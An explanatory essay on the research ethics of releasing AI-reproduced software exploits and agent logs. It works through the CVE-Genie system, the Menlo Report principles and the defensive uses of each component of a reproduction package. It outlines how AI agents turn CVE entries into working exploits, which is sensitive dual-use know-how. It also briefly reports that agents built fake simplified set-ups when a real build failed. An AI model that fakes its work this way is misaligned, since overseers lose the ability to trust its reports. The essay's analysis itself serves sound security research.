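# Publishing reproduced software exploits and AI agent logs: research ethics, disclosure and forms of release

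## What a reproduced vulnerability consists of

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or crashing a server. Reproducing a vulnerability means deliberately triggering a known flaw in a private copy of the affected software. Maintainers do this to find the cause and test a fix, security firms to assess the risk to their customers, and researchers to test new tools on real flaws. For most of the field's history, this was slow work for specialists. AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task, runs commands and reads the results) can now do much of it in minutes for a few dollars, and the software around them records every step. Whoever runs such a system then has both working attack code and a record of how it was made, and must decide what to publish.

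Reproducing a vulnerability usually starts with an entry in a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the program is a voluntary, international effort to identify, define and catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry, commonly called "a CVE", gives a flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2024-5129, and a short record, so that people can be confident they are discussing the same flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) imports the entries and adds information such as severity scores. An advisory is the notice in which a maintainer or security firm tells users about a flaw and what to update.

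A patch is the change to the code that removes the flaw. Anyone can usually read the patch for open-source software, so it also points to where the flaw was. A flaw with no fix available yet is a zero-day. A flaw that is public, and usually fixed, is an n-day, and attackers can still exploit it on machines that have not been patched. Reproducing a flaw from its CVE entry almost always involves an n-day, because the entry is already public.

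A proof of concept, or PoC, is code or input that triggers a vulnerability, showing that it is real. A malformed image that crashes a viewer is a PoC, but it is far from being a tool that a criminal could use. "Exploit" often has a stronger meaning, code that benefits an attacker. Papers on automated reproduction tend to use the two words interchangeably, so it helps to check what a given "exploit" does before judging the danger of publishing it.

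### What the public record leaves out

A CVE record can contain very little detail and does not have to include a PoC. The CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services*, a guide for people who write the records, lists the required elements: the identifier, the affected products, a description and references. A typical example is NVD's *CVE-2024-5129 Detail* (2024), which concerns Lunary, an open-source web application for teams that build on language models. Its four-sentence description covers a missing authorisation check that lets any user delete any dataset, and gives the file containing the faulty function and the affected version, 1.2.2. A reader does not learn how to install that version, which database it needs, or how to confirm that the flaw caused a deletion.

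This is partly deliberate, because advisories exist to tell administrators what to update, and people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons, as Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVE-Genie*. In their large set of recent CVEs, 49% had no PoC in the advisory. The available information is scattered across CVE entries, vendors' notices, patches and PoC collections. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that these sources rarely give the full preconditions for triggering a flaw or a reliable test of success.

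The most careful measurement of the gap, made before AI agents, is *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018). Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce each of 368 memory errors in Linux software, flaws that let an attacker tamper with what a program holds in memory. They worked from the published reports and filled in missing details only with stock assumptions. If a report didn't name an operating system, for example, they used a Linux release from about the year of the report. Working from a single website, they succeeded between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time, depending on the site. When they also read every page that an entry linked to, and the pages linked from those, they reproduced 202 of the 368 (54.9%).

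Some missing details hindered reproduction far more than others. Even after all that reading, about 95% of the vulnerabilities still lacked installation details, but the analysts could usually guess them. Missing instructions for using the PoC were a much bigger obstacle, and the analysts reproduced only 14 of the 97 vulnerabilities that lacked them. They counted the 43 cases with no PoC as failures without attempting them, because writing one from a description alone was too hard. A further 2,000 hours of debugging and guesswork then raised the share reproduced to 95.9%. Most of the missing information could therefore be recovered with enough expert time, and AI agents have changed how much of that time is needed.

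### From a CVE number to a working exploit

CVE-Genie, the system that Ullah and colleagues built, takes a CVE number and tries to reproduce the vulnerability from start to finish without human help. It ran on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The system has four stages, called processor, builder, exploiter and verifier. In the last three, a "developer" agent does the work and a "critic" agent reads the developer's log, then accepts the result or sends it back with comments. Everything runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can delete afterwards. The extended version of the paper, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, traces the system's work on the Lunary flaw.

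The processor downloads the source code of an affected version and collects the description, the patch and any advisories, all of which are public. It has an agent condense them into a structured summary, the knowledge base. For Lunary, it established that every release before 1.2.8 had the flaw and downloaded 1.2.7, a later version than the one in the NVD description. It also found a bug-bounty report and the patch, which the agent used to locate the flaw and note how the maintainers had fixed it. The processor outputs the source code, the raw CVE data and the knowledge base.

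Of fifteen CVEs that the system reproduced consistently with full information, it reproduced ten without the patch, eleven without the advisories, and nine with only the short CVE description. Because this selection favored easy cases, the last result is weak evidence of how well the system would do on CVEs in general with only a description.

Next the builder sets up the software. One agent reads the project's files without changing anything and writes a plan that includes what a finished set-up should look like, and another carries the plan out. Lunary needs a database, so the agent installed one, wrote the configuration, created the tables and started the server. The critic then confirmed that this was the real application with the vulnerable code untouched. This check is important because models tended to build a simplified imitation of the project when a set-up failed, and sometimes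 they installed the newest version of a package, which no longer had the flaw. When this stage succeeds, it produces a vulnerable environment, which is a runnable copy of the affected version with the services it needs, plus notes on how to reach it.

The exploiter produces the attack code and a written explanation of it. Its developer agent read the relevant part of Lunary's source, tried the flaw against the running server, and wrote a short script that deletes a dataset without logging in. The script contains no set-up code and needs only network access to the application. This makes it a clean research artefact, but would also let it work against someone else's unpatched server.

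The verifier is modeled on capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. It is a script that prints such a string only if the exploit had the effect described in the CVE. In the Lunary case, it places a dataset in the database, runs the exploit unchanged, and checks whether the dataset is gone. The critic rejected earlier drafts, which relied on a fake server.

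Once the critic approves the verifier, CVE-Genie saves a snapshot of the virtual machine, the two scripts, the time and cost, and all the agents' conversations. The Lunary run took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

A passing verifier is good evidence that an exploit works, but it can mislead. Ullah and colleagues checked 50 passing runs by hand and found all 50 correct. In 12 of 50 reported failures, they found that the exploit had worked, so the system is more likely to miss a success than to report a false one. Some of its verifiers for denial-of-service flaws (those that make a program crash or hang) use thresholds, such as three seconds of running time, and could give a different result on a slower machine. The criteria for the manual check did not include running the exploit against patched software, where it should fail.

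In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) ran that test on a different collection of 102 AI-driven reproductions. Of the 30 cases that yielded a verdict, 20 still signalled success on the patched version. One script would crash any version of the OpenSSL encryption library, patched or not, so the crash had nothing to do with the CVE in question. All of Chen's cases came from a single benchmark, so the two-thirds rate may not apply to CVE-Genie. The test takes little effort compared with the consequences of being wrong, and anyone about to publish a package would do well to run it first.

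### Scale and cost

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three attempts at each and a limit of $5 and 45 minutes. It reproduced 428 of them, about 51%, across 267 projects and 22 programming languages. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes failures, the total was about $2,300. The success rate varied by type of software, from 73% for libraries and frameworks to 45% for web applications and 18% for desktop programs.

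In 198 of the 413 unsuccessful cases, CVE-Genie ran out of time or money. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a similar, later system, lists the other reported causes as 110 set-up failures and 52 miscellaneous errors. Higher limits or better models should therefore make some of these cases reproducible, and later work supports this. A system by He and colleagues reproduced 34 of 79 CVEs that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce. On the full set of 200, it reproduced 112, and 52 of the 88 failures occurred while the agents were still building the environment. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, report success rates of 82.9% and 54.3% on two benchmarks. The test sets differ too much to rank the systems by these percentages, but CVE-Genie's 51% is clearly not an upper limit.

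The two versions of the CVE-Genie paper give different figures for the share of successes that had no earlier PoC, a number the debate over publishing relies on. The conference version reports 46%, while the extended version by Ullah and colleagues reports 54%, or 231 cases. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the most likely explanation is that one version swapped the groups with and without a PoC. The lower figure is more believable. In the extended version's breakdown of the 25 most common types of flaw, successes with an earlier PoC outnumber those without by 178 to 117. The 54% figure would also mean that CVE-Genie did better on CVEs without a PoC than on those with one, which would be odd. At 46%, CVE-Genie wrote exploits for roughly 197 flaws whose advisories had included none.

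The manual study by Mu and colleagues took 3,600 hours, or about ten hours per vulnerability, whereas CVE-Genie's successful runs took around 18 minutes in its developers' preliminary tests. Five analysts did the manual reproduction. Ullah and colleagues mistakenly attribute the hours to 43 people, who were in fact outside professionals answering a survey, and He and colleagues repeat the error. The two sets of times are not directly comparable. Mu and colleagues repeated many attempts to compare sources of information, which inflates the hours. They also worked only on memory errors, some of which CVE-Genie handles badly (it reproduced three of ten "use after free" flaws, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released). The analysts eventually got nearly everything to work, while CVE-Genie got about half. Even allowing generously for these differences, a job that took an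 expert more than a working day can now be automated and costs a few dollars.

### What the authors published, and what there is to decide

A reproduction package consists of the environment, the exploit, the verifier and the agent log, which records the messages, commands, tool outputs and failed attempts during a run. Mu and colleagues had already published 368 reproduced cases in 2018, with corrected reports, proof-of-concept files and ready-made environments. Agents have since increased the number of reproductions and added the log.

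Ullah and colleagues released nearly all of this material. They had limited the study to CVEs with a public patch and judged the benefits greater than the risk of misuse. The source code of CVE-Genie is public, as are the runs of every reproduced CVE, which can be browsed in a web application. They also released a separate archive of the experiments, including the runs on all 841 CVEs, because they hope others will use the logs to train cheaper models. The saved virtual machines are the only notable omission from their list.

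| Component | In the Lunary run | In the authors' list of released material |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable environment | Lunary 1.2.7 and its database, running in a virtual machine | No machine snapshot, though the logs show how the agents built it |
| Exploit | A short script that deletes a dataset without logging in | Yes |
| Verifier | A script that plants a dataset, runs the exploit and checks the database | Yes |
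| Agent log | The agents' conversations, with commands and critics' verdicts | Yes, from the large study as a whole |

Teams differ in what they include in a reproduced vulnerability. After a success, the system built by He and colleagues exports the environment, the proof of concept, the evidence for the verdict, and notes on where each item came from. After a failure, it keeps only the working files and the outputs of completed stages. When it cannot preserve enough of the environment, it labels the package as metadata only, or as not known to run on another machine.

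Each of the four components needs its own decision about publication, as does the system that made them if it might also be released. A team could share the environment, which is often the hardest part to build, and withhold the exploit. It could also publish the verifier so that others can test their own attempts, provided the verifier does not reveal the exploit. The log is harder to treat separately because it overlaps with all the other components. In the Lunary run, the agent tried the attack by hand before writing the exploit script, so publishing the full log without the script would have withheld very little. Logs can also contain things that nobody set out to reproduce. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), a walkthrough of agent logs from a contest in automated bug-finding, mentions that some of the team's logs contained bugs that vendors had not yet patched.

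## The Menlo Report's principles as questions about a release

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) is computer security's standard reference for decisions like these, although researchers cite it less often than its reputation suggests. It sets out four ethical principles for research on information and communication technology: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Its companion, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), adds practical questions and case studies. Both predate AI agents. They help a team work out whom a package could hurt and what it should find out before publishing, but neither offers a pass-or-fail test for a release.

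### From medical research to computer security

The Menlo principles come mostly from medicine. In a study that began in Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932, doctors watched syphilis run its course in poor Black men and withheld penicillin even after they knew it worked. The study became public in 1972, and two years later Congress created a national commission on research ethics. In its Belmont Report of 1979, the commission named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the three principles for research on human beings. The Common Rule, the set of federal regulations that put these principles into practice, requires an ethics board to review government-funded research on human subjects.

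Under the Common Rule, people are human subjects if a researcher obtains data by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, or obtains private information that identifies them. A team that rebuilds Lunary in its own virtual machine does none of this, so its ethics board may well decline to review the project, even though the resulting script could delete a stranger's data. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, point out that boards can turn away work on vulnerability disclosure because it has no human subjects, or may lack the expertise to judge it. They describe a study in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel without the developers' consent. The researchers' board classed it as research without human subjects, but other researchers and open-source developers judged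 it unethical, and the authors withdrew the paper.

The Menlo working group wanted to close this gap. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) describes it as a group of computer scientists, lawyers and US government funders who drew on past controversies. The group listed the exploitation and disclosure of vulnerabilities among the kinds of research that had gone ahead with too little ethical thought. Its main change to the Belmont model was to ask whether research could harm anyone, not only its subjects. Bailey and colleagues explain why computing needs this wider question. In a drug trial, researchers meet the volunteers, whose number roughly limits how many people can be harmed. Security research can affect millions of machines within seconds, and the researchers may never learn who owns them. The group also added the fourth principle because computing research is subject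 to so many overlapping and conflicting laws.

The Menlo Report is guidance and has no legal force. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded the work and published a draft for comment in December 2011. Officials stressed in the department's *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012) that the text is not official policy and does not authorise any action in the name of ethical research. Its influence comes mainly from conferences. In 2024, three of the four leading security conferences referred authors to it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published that year and found that only 36 named the report, though 251 discussed something that matched one of its principles. DHS has since archived the report without naming a successor.

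### Whom a release affects

A Menlo analysis starts by identifying the stakeholders, everyone the research could help or harm. The working group's list includes researchers, users, police forces and society as a whole. A narrower list is more useful for a reproduction package.

| Stakeholder | Possible gain from a release | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | A way to test the fix, now and after later changes | Urgent, often unpaid work at a time they did not choose |
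| Users who patch late | A stronger reason to update | Attacks on systems they have not fixed |
| Defenders | Realistic material for testing their tools | Extra incidents to handle if attacks follow |
| Independent researchers | Environments they could not afford to build at scale | Exclusion, if access depends on having an institution |
| Attackers | Working code, or a record of how to produce it | Fewer targets, if the release speeds up patching |
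| Model providers | Evidence of what their models can do | A public record of how people got a model to write exploits |

Attackers have a row because the Menlo Report includes "malicious actors" so that researchers think through what such people would do with published results. Researchers should treat attackers' gains as a danger to reduce and don't have to weigh them as benefits. Bailey and colleagues group attackers with researchers and vendors as "key" stakeholders, whose actions can decide the outcome. In the Lunary case, the maintainers had already released a fix, so the outcome for an unpatched server depends largely on whether its owner or an attacker acts first.

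The rows overlap. A small company running an old copy of Lunary is a late patcher, and also a defender if it employs anyone to look after security. The table omits the people whose data the company holds, who didn't choose the software and cannot update it. Model providers are missing from the Menlo list because they barely existed in 2012. The nearest category is the owners of networks and platforms, who have commercial interests and some power to prevent harm.

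This way of working is still in use, though the report no longer has official status. USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, requires a stakeholder-based ethics analysis in every submission starting with its 2026 meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*.

### Respect for persons

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are not. Medical researchers apply this principle through informed consent. They explain the risks in plain language, and volunteers decide whether to take part and can withdraw later. The Menlo Report extends the principle to people who are not the target of the research but are affected by it.

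Consent is hard to apply to a public release. Nobody has a list of everyone who runs an old version of an open-source program, and no one can withdraw from the effects of a script that strangers have already copied. An ethics board can waive consent, but one condition is that the study poses no more than minimal risk, which is disputed for an exploit that works over a network against unpatched servers. The working group suggests that a service provider may sometimes consent on its customers' behalf. Open-source maintainers usually can't do this, because they have no contract with their users and often don't know who those users are. Telling the maintainer before publishing is worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't count as the users' consent.

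The part of the principle that still applies is a duty to give people a fair chance to protect themselves. Before publishing, a team can ask whether those at risk have had a warning that they could find and understand. An advisory that names the affected versions serves this purpose, but a repository of several hundred exploits does not, because the administrator of a small site is unlikely to read it. The team should also ask whose information is in the package. An environment may contain real email addresses or access keys, and a log may quote people who reported the bug. Bailey and colleagues add that consent to one use of data does not extend to another. Someone who gave the team a configuration file to help reproduce a flaw has not agreed to its release in a public dataset.

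### Beneficence

Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximising probable benefit and assessing both systematically. It doesn't require research to be harmless. The working group warned that refusing all risk would stop useful research, and that ignoring risk would hurt people. A team therefore has to identify and balance the harms and benefits, reduce the harm, and plan for any that still happens.

Harms need to be identified specifically, because "attackers could misuse this" is true of almost any security research. For the Lunary exploit, the harm is the deletion of datasets on servers running a version older than 1.2.8. The team would want to know roughly how many such servers an outsider can reach, whether their owners are likely to have backups, and whether anyone has already published an exploit. Other flaws can cause much more severe harm. In 2008, as Bailey and colleagues recount, researchers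 demonstrated wireless attacks on an implanted heart defibrillator that could change or disable a patient's treatment. A package of several hundred CVEs may contain flaws that differ this widely in severity, so a single assessment of the whole dataset will be wrong about many of them.

The Menlo Report asks researchers to weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, so the team's own publications and publicity do not count as benefits. Bailey and colleagues ask whether the intended beneficiary can act on the results. A maintainer, for example, can run a verifier after each code change to check whether the flaw has returned. This helps only if the verifier is sound, which Chen's test gives reason to doubt. A faulty verifier would give defenders false alarms.

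The working group judges this balancing by the standard of a "reasonable researcher" with the knowledge and judgment that the field expects. It also requires researchers to explain the risks themselves rather than leave them for reviewers to find. A more precise question, from the companion, is who is likely to act first on the information. Two curves starting on the day of release can show this, one for the share of vulnerable systems that attackers have exploited and one for the share that owners have fixed. If the release makes owners patch sooner and attackers are slow to use it, it probably does good. If attackers move within a day and owners take months, it probably does harm. These curves also need to be compared with the ones expected if the team published nothing, because attackers may have been able to write the exploit anyway.

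Harm reduction means looking for a less harmful version of the release that keeps most of the benefit. The defibrillator researchers published the existence and effects of their attacks but left out details of the protocol, and avoided discussing attacks from more than about a centimetre away. Also in 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a practical attack on the system that translates internet names into addresses, in software serving between 40% and 70% of internet users. He coordinated the fixes before presenting the details. For a reproduction package, the equivalent is to release only the components needed for the intended benefit.

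Planning how to respond if harm occurs is probably the step that publication makes hardest. The Menlo Report recommends preparing a list of people to contact and considering unlikely but severe outcomes. The companion includes the question of what would make the team stop. Stopping is harder here than in a drug trial, because a team cannot recall an exploit once others have copied it. The team can still remove its own copy, correct a faulty verifier, warn the maintainer and give defenders signs of an attack to look for. It should decide in advance who will do this, since the student who ran the experiments may have left by the time an attack happens. Because so little is reversible after release, the team needs a better estimate of harm beforehand than it would for an experiment it could stop.

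### Justice

A release can do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to the people it harms. Justice, in the Belmont tradition, requires a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of research. The principle originally concerned the choice of subjects, and one of its tests is whether those who bear the burdens are also likely to benefit. The Menlo Report briefly applies it to vulnerabilities. Publishing a new flaw may burden developers and, in the short term, help malicious actors more than anyone else. The balance changes over time because attackers may use the information faster than others can fix the problem.

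In one of the companion's case studies, an anonymous researcher began trying in May 2009 to explain flaws in Kloxo, a program for managing web servers, to the company that made it. After about two weeks the researcher gave up and posted a full analysis with exploit details. Within days, attackers hit several sites that used the software, and one British hosting company lost more than 100,000 customer accounts. Bailey and colleagues do not establish that the attackers used the posted exploits, though the timing suggests it. The dispute was between the researcher and the software company, and neither had consulted the account holders. Kloxo's flaws were new, so the case is more extreme than publishing an n-day exploit, but users who patch late are in a similar position to those customers.

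Organisations patch late for many reasons. A hospital may need to test an update before installing it on equipment that must not fail. A small charity may depend on a volunteer who looks at the server once a month. Some organisations don't know they have the affected program, because it came inside another product. The companion describes these as differences in "response capacity", the ability and willingness to understand a warning and act on it. Organisations with little response capacity are the most exposed when an exploit appears.

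They are also the least able to use a reproduction package. Turning hundreds of environments and verifiers into better detection takes engineers, computing power and time, which a security company or well-funded laboratory has. The researchers who built the dataset gain a publication. The charity with the volunteer gets, at best, an improved security product some years later, if it can afford one. The groups with the least capacity therefore bear most of the risk while better-equipped groups receive most of the direct benefit, which is close to the arrangement that the Belmont test of fairness is meant to rule out.

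Automation increases the imbalance. With a system like CVE-Genie, one team can create risk for the users of hundreds of programs at once, including obscure ones whose maintainers have never dealt with a published exploit. The risk to each program may be slight, but the team is unlikely to know much about the people who depend on any of these programs.

There are good replies to this argument. Secrecy helps late patchers only if attackers lack the exploit. If attackers already have it, publishing it could help by prompting suppliers to act. Late patchers also benefit indirectly when researchers build better tools. Some are also more to blame than others. The Menlo principle lists need, effort, contribution and merit as grounds for distributing benefits, and a large company that ignores a free update for a year has a weaker claim to protection than a clinic that cannot install it. These replies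 justify some releases but don't remove the problem, because the company's customers had no part in its decision, and an attacker who scans the internet for old versions will hit the clinic as readily as the company.

Restricting access protects people who patch late, but it can be unjust to others. Someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and the easiest evidence to check is a university or company email address. Relying on that evidence excludes independent researchers, many open-source maintainers, and people in countries where few institutions do this work. The Menlo Report includes independent researchers among its intended readers. It also tells researchers not to include or exclude people for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the research. That rule concerns participation in studies, but the reasoning applies equally well to sharing the results. A person's skill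 and intended use are relevant to whether they should receive an exploit, and their employer is at most a rough indication of both.

For a reproduction package, the principle suggests questions such as these:

- Who will still be running the vulnerable version on the day of release, and what is stopping them from updating?
- Does the package include anything that helps those people directly, such as a safe way to check whether they are affected?
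- Which maintainers will have to do extra work, and will the team help them with it?
- Could a capable researcher with no institution get access, and who would hear an appeal against a refusal?

Beneficence and justice can support different decisions about the same release. Suppose that publishing an exploit would help a thousand organisations improve their defences but lead to attacks on twenty that had not patched. Beneficence favours publishing if it would prevent more harm than it causes. The twenty still have a complaint based on justice, since they bear the harm while others get most of the benefit. If the team instead shares the exploit with only ten large security companies, those companies could provide most of the protection with much less risk of a leak. Beneficence may favour this too, but independent researchers have a complaint because they are excluded. Justice therefore does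 not consistently favour secrecy or openness, but it can suggest improvements to either option, such as waiting until more of the twenty have patched or judging applicants for access on their plans and past work.

Researchers seem to think much less about fairness than about the overall balance of risks and benefits. In Sri Ramulu and colleagues' survey of 2024 papers, 159 discussed balancing risks and benefits, while only 18 discussed fairness and equity. Many papers had little reason to raise either subject. The counts are rough because the reviewers skimmed the papers and searched for keywords, but a ninefold difference is hard to explain by missed passages alone.

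### Respect for law and public interest

The fourth principle has two parts. The first, compliance, requires researchers to find out which laws, contracts and policies apply to their work, though they need not become lawyers. Bailey and colleagues recommend starting with the people whose interests the law protects, because a search for what each statute forbids tends to become a search for loopholes. For a reproduction package, the team would ask who owns the old version of the software in the environment, whose systems the exploit could reach, and what terms the team accepted to use a commercial AI model. If laws conflict or work against the public interest, the Menlo Report expects researchers to have an ethical justification for their choice and to accept the consequences, but it takes no position on when breaking a bad law is right.

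The second part, transparency and accountability, is the strongest support for publication in the four principles. Researchers should document their methods, data, results and ethical reasoning, and make them available to others. A claim that an AI system reproduced half of the CVEs it tried is hard to believe if nobody outside the team can examine a single success. But the working group made this duty subject to beneficence, so the form and extent of disclosure can vary with the danger. The useful question is how much outsiders need to see to check the claim. A random sample of verifiers and results might be enough to test a success rate, and an independent group could examine the exploits in private. A team that withholds something can still say what it withheld, why, and whom to contact with an objection.

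### How well the framework fits

Most of the Menlo Report concerns studies that affect people or their systems while they are under way, such as monitoring networks of hijacked computers, recording internet traffic or sending fake phishing emails. Its long passages on consent and debriefing are of little help with an experiment that runs in a virtual machine and becomes dangerous only on publication. The report does have a paragraph on managing vulnerability disclosures, and its companion compares private, limited and full disclosure and lists factors to consider, including the vendor's record of dealing with researchers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) therefore goes a little too far in saying that the report ignores the subject. But this advice is mostly about flaws that the vendor has yet to fix. With an n-day like Lunary's, the maintainers have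 already fixed the flaw, and the remaining question is whether to add a working exploit to what the public already knows.

A more serious weakness is that the report gives no rule for weighing harms against benefits. The Department of Homeland Security received sixteen public comments on the draft, and some asked how researchers were supposed to estimate and quantify the two. In its reply, the department promised clearer wording but offered no method of estimation. The revised text would refer to potential rather than certain harms, mention the publication of information that others could use to cause harm, and better explain the difference between benefits to society and risks to subjects. The final report acknowledges that the field's ability to foresee benefits is "particularly immature". The companion ends with an invented case in which researchers publish a proof of concept, share captured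 malware with a restricted group, and reveal a flaw in a device after its operators fail to reply. Bailey and colleagues pose questions about the case but do not answer them.

Better data would not settle every such case, because the principles draw on two moral traditions that sometimes conflict. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) illustrates this with constructed dilemmas. In one, researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and they must decide whether to tell the public. No one can fix the flaw, and by stipulation no one will ever exploit it. Under consequence-based reasoning, which considers only outcomes, the researchers should stay silent, because disclosure would frighten patients and lead some to refuse or remove a device that adds ten years to their lives. Under duty-based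 reasoning, the researchers must disclose the flaw even if most patients would rather not know, because patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies.

The patients have a right to know that the flaw exists, but this does not amount to a duty-based argument for publishing exploits. For an n-day, the CVE entry has already made the flaw public, and a working script adds little to an administrator's ability to make an informed choice. Duty-based reasoning may even count against release, since it does not let benefits to many people cancel a wrong done to a few. In another of the dilemmas, researchers consider studying stolen job applications against the applicants' wishes, in order to expose bias in hiring software. On a strict Kantian view they must not, because they would be using the applicants merely as a means. Publishing an exploit exposes late patchers to danger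 but does not use them, because its benefits do not depend on anyone attacking them. Whether that is wrong depends on how far people must go to avoid helping a third party do harm, and duty-based theories disagree about this.

Kohno and colleagues note that a framework combining several principles needs rules for which one takes priority when they conflict, and that the Menlo Report has none. A team that has already decided to publish can therefore usually find a principle to justify its decision. Kohno and colleagues advise researchers to do the ethical analysis before deciding, state their own interests in the outcome, and reason from more than one framework. Readers can then see and judge any conflict between the frameworks.

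They also suggest a procedure they call ethics modelling. For each stakeholder, the team lists what is at stake, then records the benefits, harms and effects on people's rights under every option, both with and without an attacker. For example, a company that still runs Lunary 1.2.7 could lose its datasets. If no attacker appears, it loses nothing whether the team publishes or not. If one does appear, the company may lose the data to the team's script if it was published, or to an exploit the attacker wrote or found elsewhere if it was not. Only the difference between these two risks counts against the release, and estimating it requires evidence about attackers that an ethical framework cannot provide.

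## What defenders and researchers gain, component by component

A release is worth its risk only if it lets defenders or researchers do something they could not do with the CVE entry and the patch alone. The clearest gain is better data for people who build tools to find or repair flaws. They need real flaws to test their tools on, but the large public collections contain many errors and much software that no longer builds. A package that runs can help with both problems, though most uses need only part of it.

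### Wrong labels and broken builds

Most large collections of vulnerable code come from patches. A script finds the change that fixed a CVE, then labels the old version of each modified function vulnerable and the new version safe. Ullah and colleagues describe several problems with this method. A security fix can also modify harmless code, which the script then labels vulnerable. A function cut out of its program loses the context that made it dangerous, and the "safe" version may contain a different flaw.

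*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a manual check of vulnerability datasets that found 60% of labels correct in DiverseVul, 51.7% in CVEfixes and 25% in Big-Vul. If the last figure is right, a tool trained on Big-Vul learns mostly from wrong labels, and a tool tested on it can be marked wrong for correct answers.

With a runnable case, researchers can check the label themselves by triggering the flaw in the old version and confirming that the same input does nothing in the patched one. The hard part is getting old software to run. Mei and colleagues randomly sampled 100 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes). Google's own tool reproduced 37 of them. For the other 63, the old versions failed to build.

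Dependencies were the biggest problem. Google's tool restores the old version of a program but combines it with current versions of the other software it needs, which may not be compatible with it. The tool reproduced 27 of the 47 flaws in programs with a single component, and none of the 24 in programs with five or more. Download links also stop working when projects move to new hosts. ARVO, Mei and colleagues' system, fetches each dependency as it was at the time and redirects dead links. It reproduced 81 of the same 100 flaws.

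Running the old versions also showed that about 14.5% of Google's records were wrong. In one case, OSS-Fuzz listed a change that had only edited the README file as the fix for a memory flaw in libheif, an image library. The real fix came nearly two years later, and in the meantime attackers could use the record to find an input that triggered the flaw. Mei and colleagues reported more than 300 other flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed but that still crashed the latest version of the software.

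### What each use requires

Ullah and colleagues list ten uses for reproduced CVEs, from testing fuzzers to training penetration testers, but they discuss the package as a whole. A team deciding what to release needs to consider each component separately. It also helps to distinguish an input that only triggers the flaw from a full exploit.

| Use | Vulnerable environment | Triggering input | Full exploit | Agent log |
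|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing scanners that look for vulnerable installations | Yes, with a patched copy for comparison | No | No | No |
| Training and testing tools that analyse code | Source code of both versions is often enough | To confirm the labels | No | No |
| Testing fuzzers | Yes | To confirm that the flaw is reachable | No | No |
| Checking patches | Yes, before and after the patch | Yes, ideally several | Rarely | No |
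| Triage of bug reports | Yes | Yes, sent privately | Only if the severity is in dispute | No |
| Writing detection rules | Helpful for recording an attack | Sometimes enough | Often | No |
| Teaching | Yes | Instructor only | Instructor only | Optional |
| Rehearsing attacks on a company's own defences | Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Measuring what AI agents can do | Yes, with a verifier | Organisers only | Organisers only | To check a reported result |
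| Training AI agents | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Yes, to imitate successful runs |

Only two of the defensive uses, writing detection rules and rehearsing attacks, normally require giving other people a full exploit. A company that makes a scanner, for example, can test its product without attacking anything. It needs a vulnerable installation and a patched one, to check that the scanner flags only the vulnerable one.

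The best argument for publishing triggering inputs is that they help maintainers check patches. A maintainer can run the input against the fixed version and again after every later change. A single input can mislead, however, because the crash may stop when an unrelated change makes the flaw unreachable. Mei and colleagues estimate that ARVO identifies the wrong patch in about one case in ten, mainly for this reason. They therefore keep duplicate reports of a flaw, since each includes an input that may reach it by a different route.

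Extra inputs can reveal flaws that remain after a patch. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce known flaws, and 759 of the agents' inputs also crashed versions that were supposed to contain the fix. The researchers examined these crashes and found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects, along with some new flaws. A crash was enough to show that something was wrong, so nobody had to turn it into a usable attack. Checking a patch also requires ordinary tests of whether the software still works, because a patch that disables a feature will stop the crash too. ARVO does not supply such tests (*CyberGym-E2E*, 2026).

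Detection rules are harder to write without an exploit. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack, so whoever writes a rule needs to know what the attack looks like. A file that only crashes a program may look different from one that takes control of it. The team that holds the exploit could write the rule and publish only that. The rule would give attackers a hint, but it would help them much less than working code would.

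Triage is a good reason to make reproduction packages, but it doesn't require publishing them, because the reporter can send one to the maintainer privately. Maintainers receive many reports of flaws, a growing number of them written with AI, and have to work out which are real. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, suggest that people who report a flaw attach a runnable case. The maintainer could then run it with one command and, without studying the exploit, see for instance that an ordinary user had gained administrator rights.

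Teaching doesn't require a published exploit, because students can work out the attack themselves in a vulnerable environment while the instructor keeps the solution. Nguyen and colleagues add that older vulnerabilities are often easier to adapt for students, so a course can use flaws that few machines still have.

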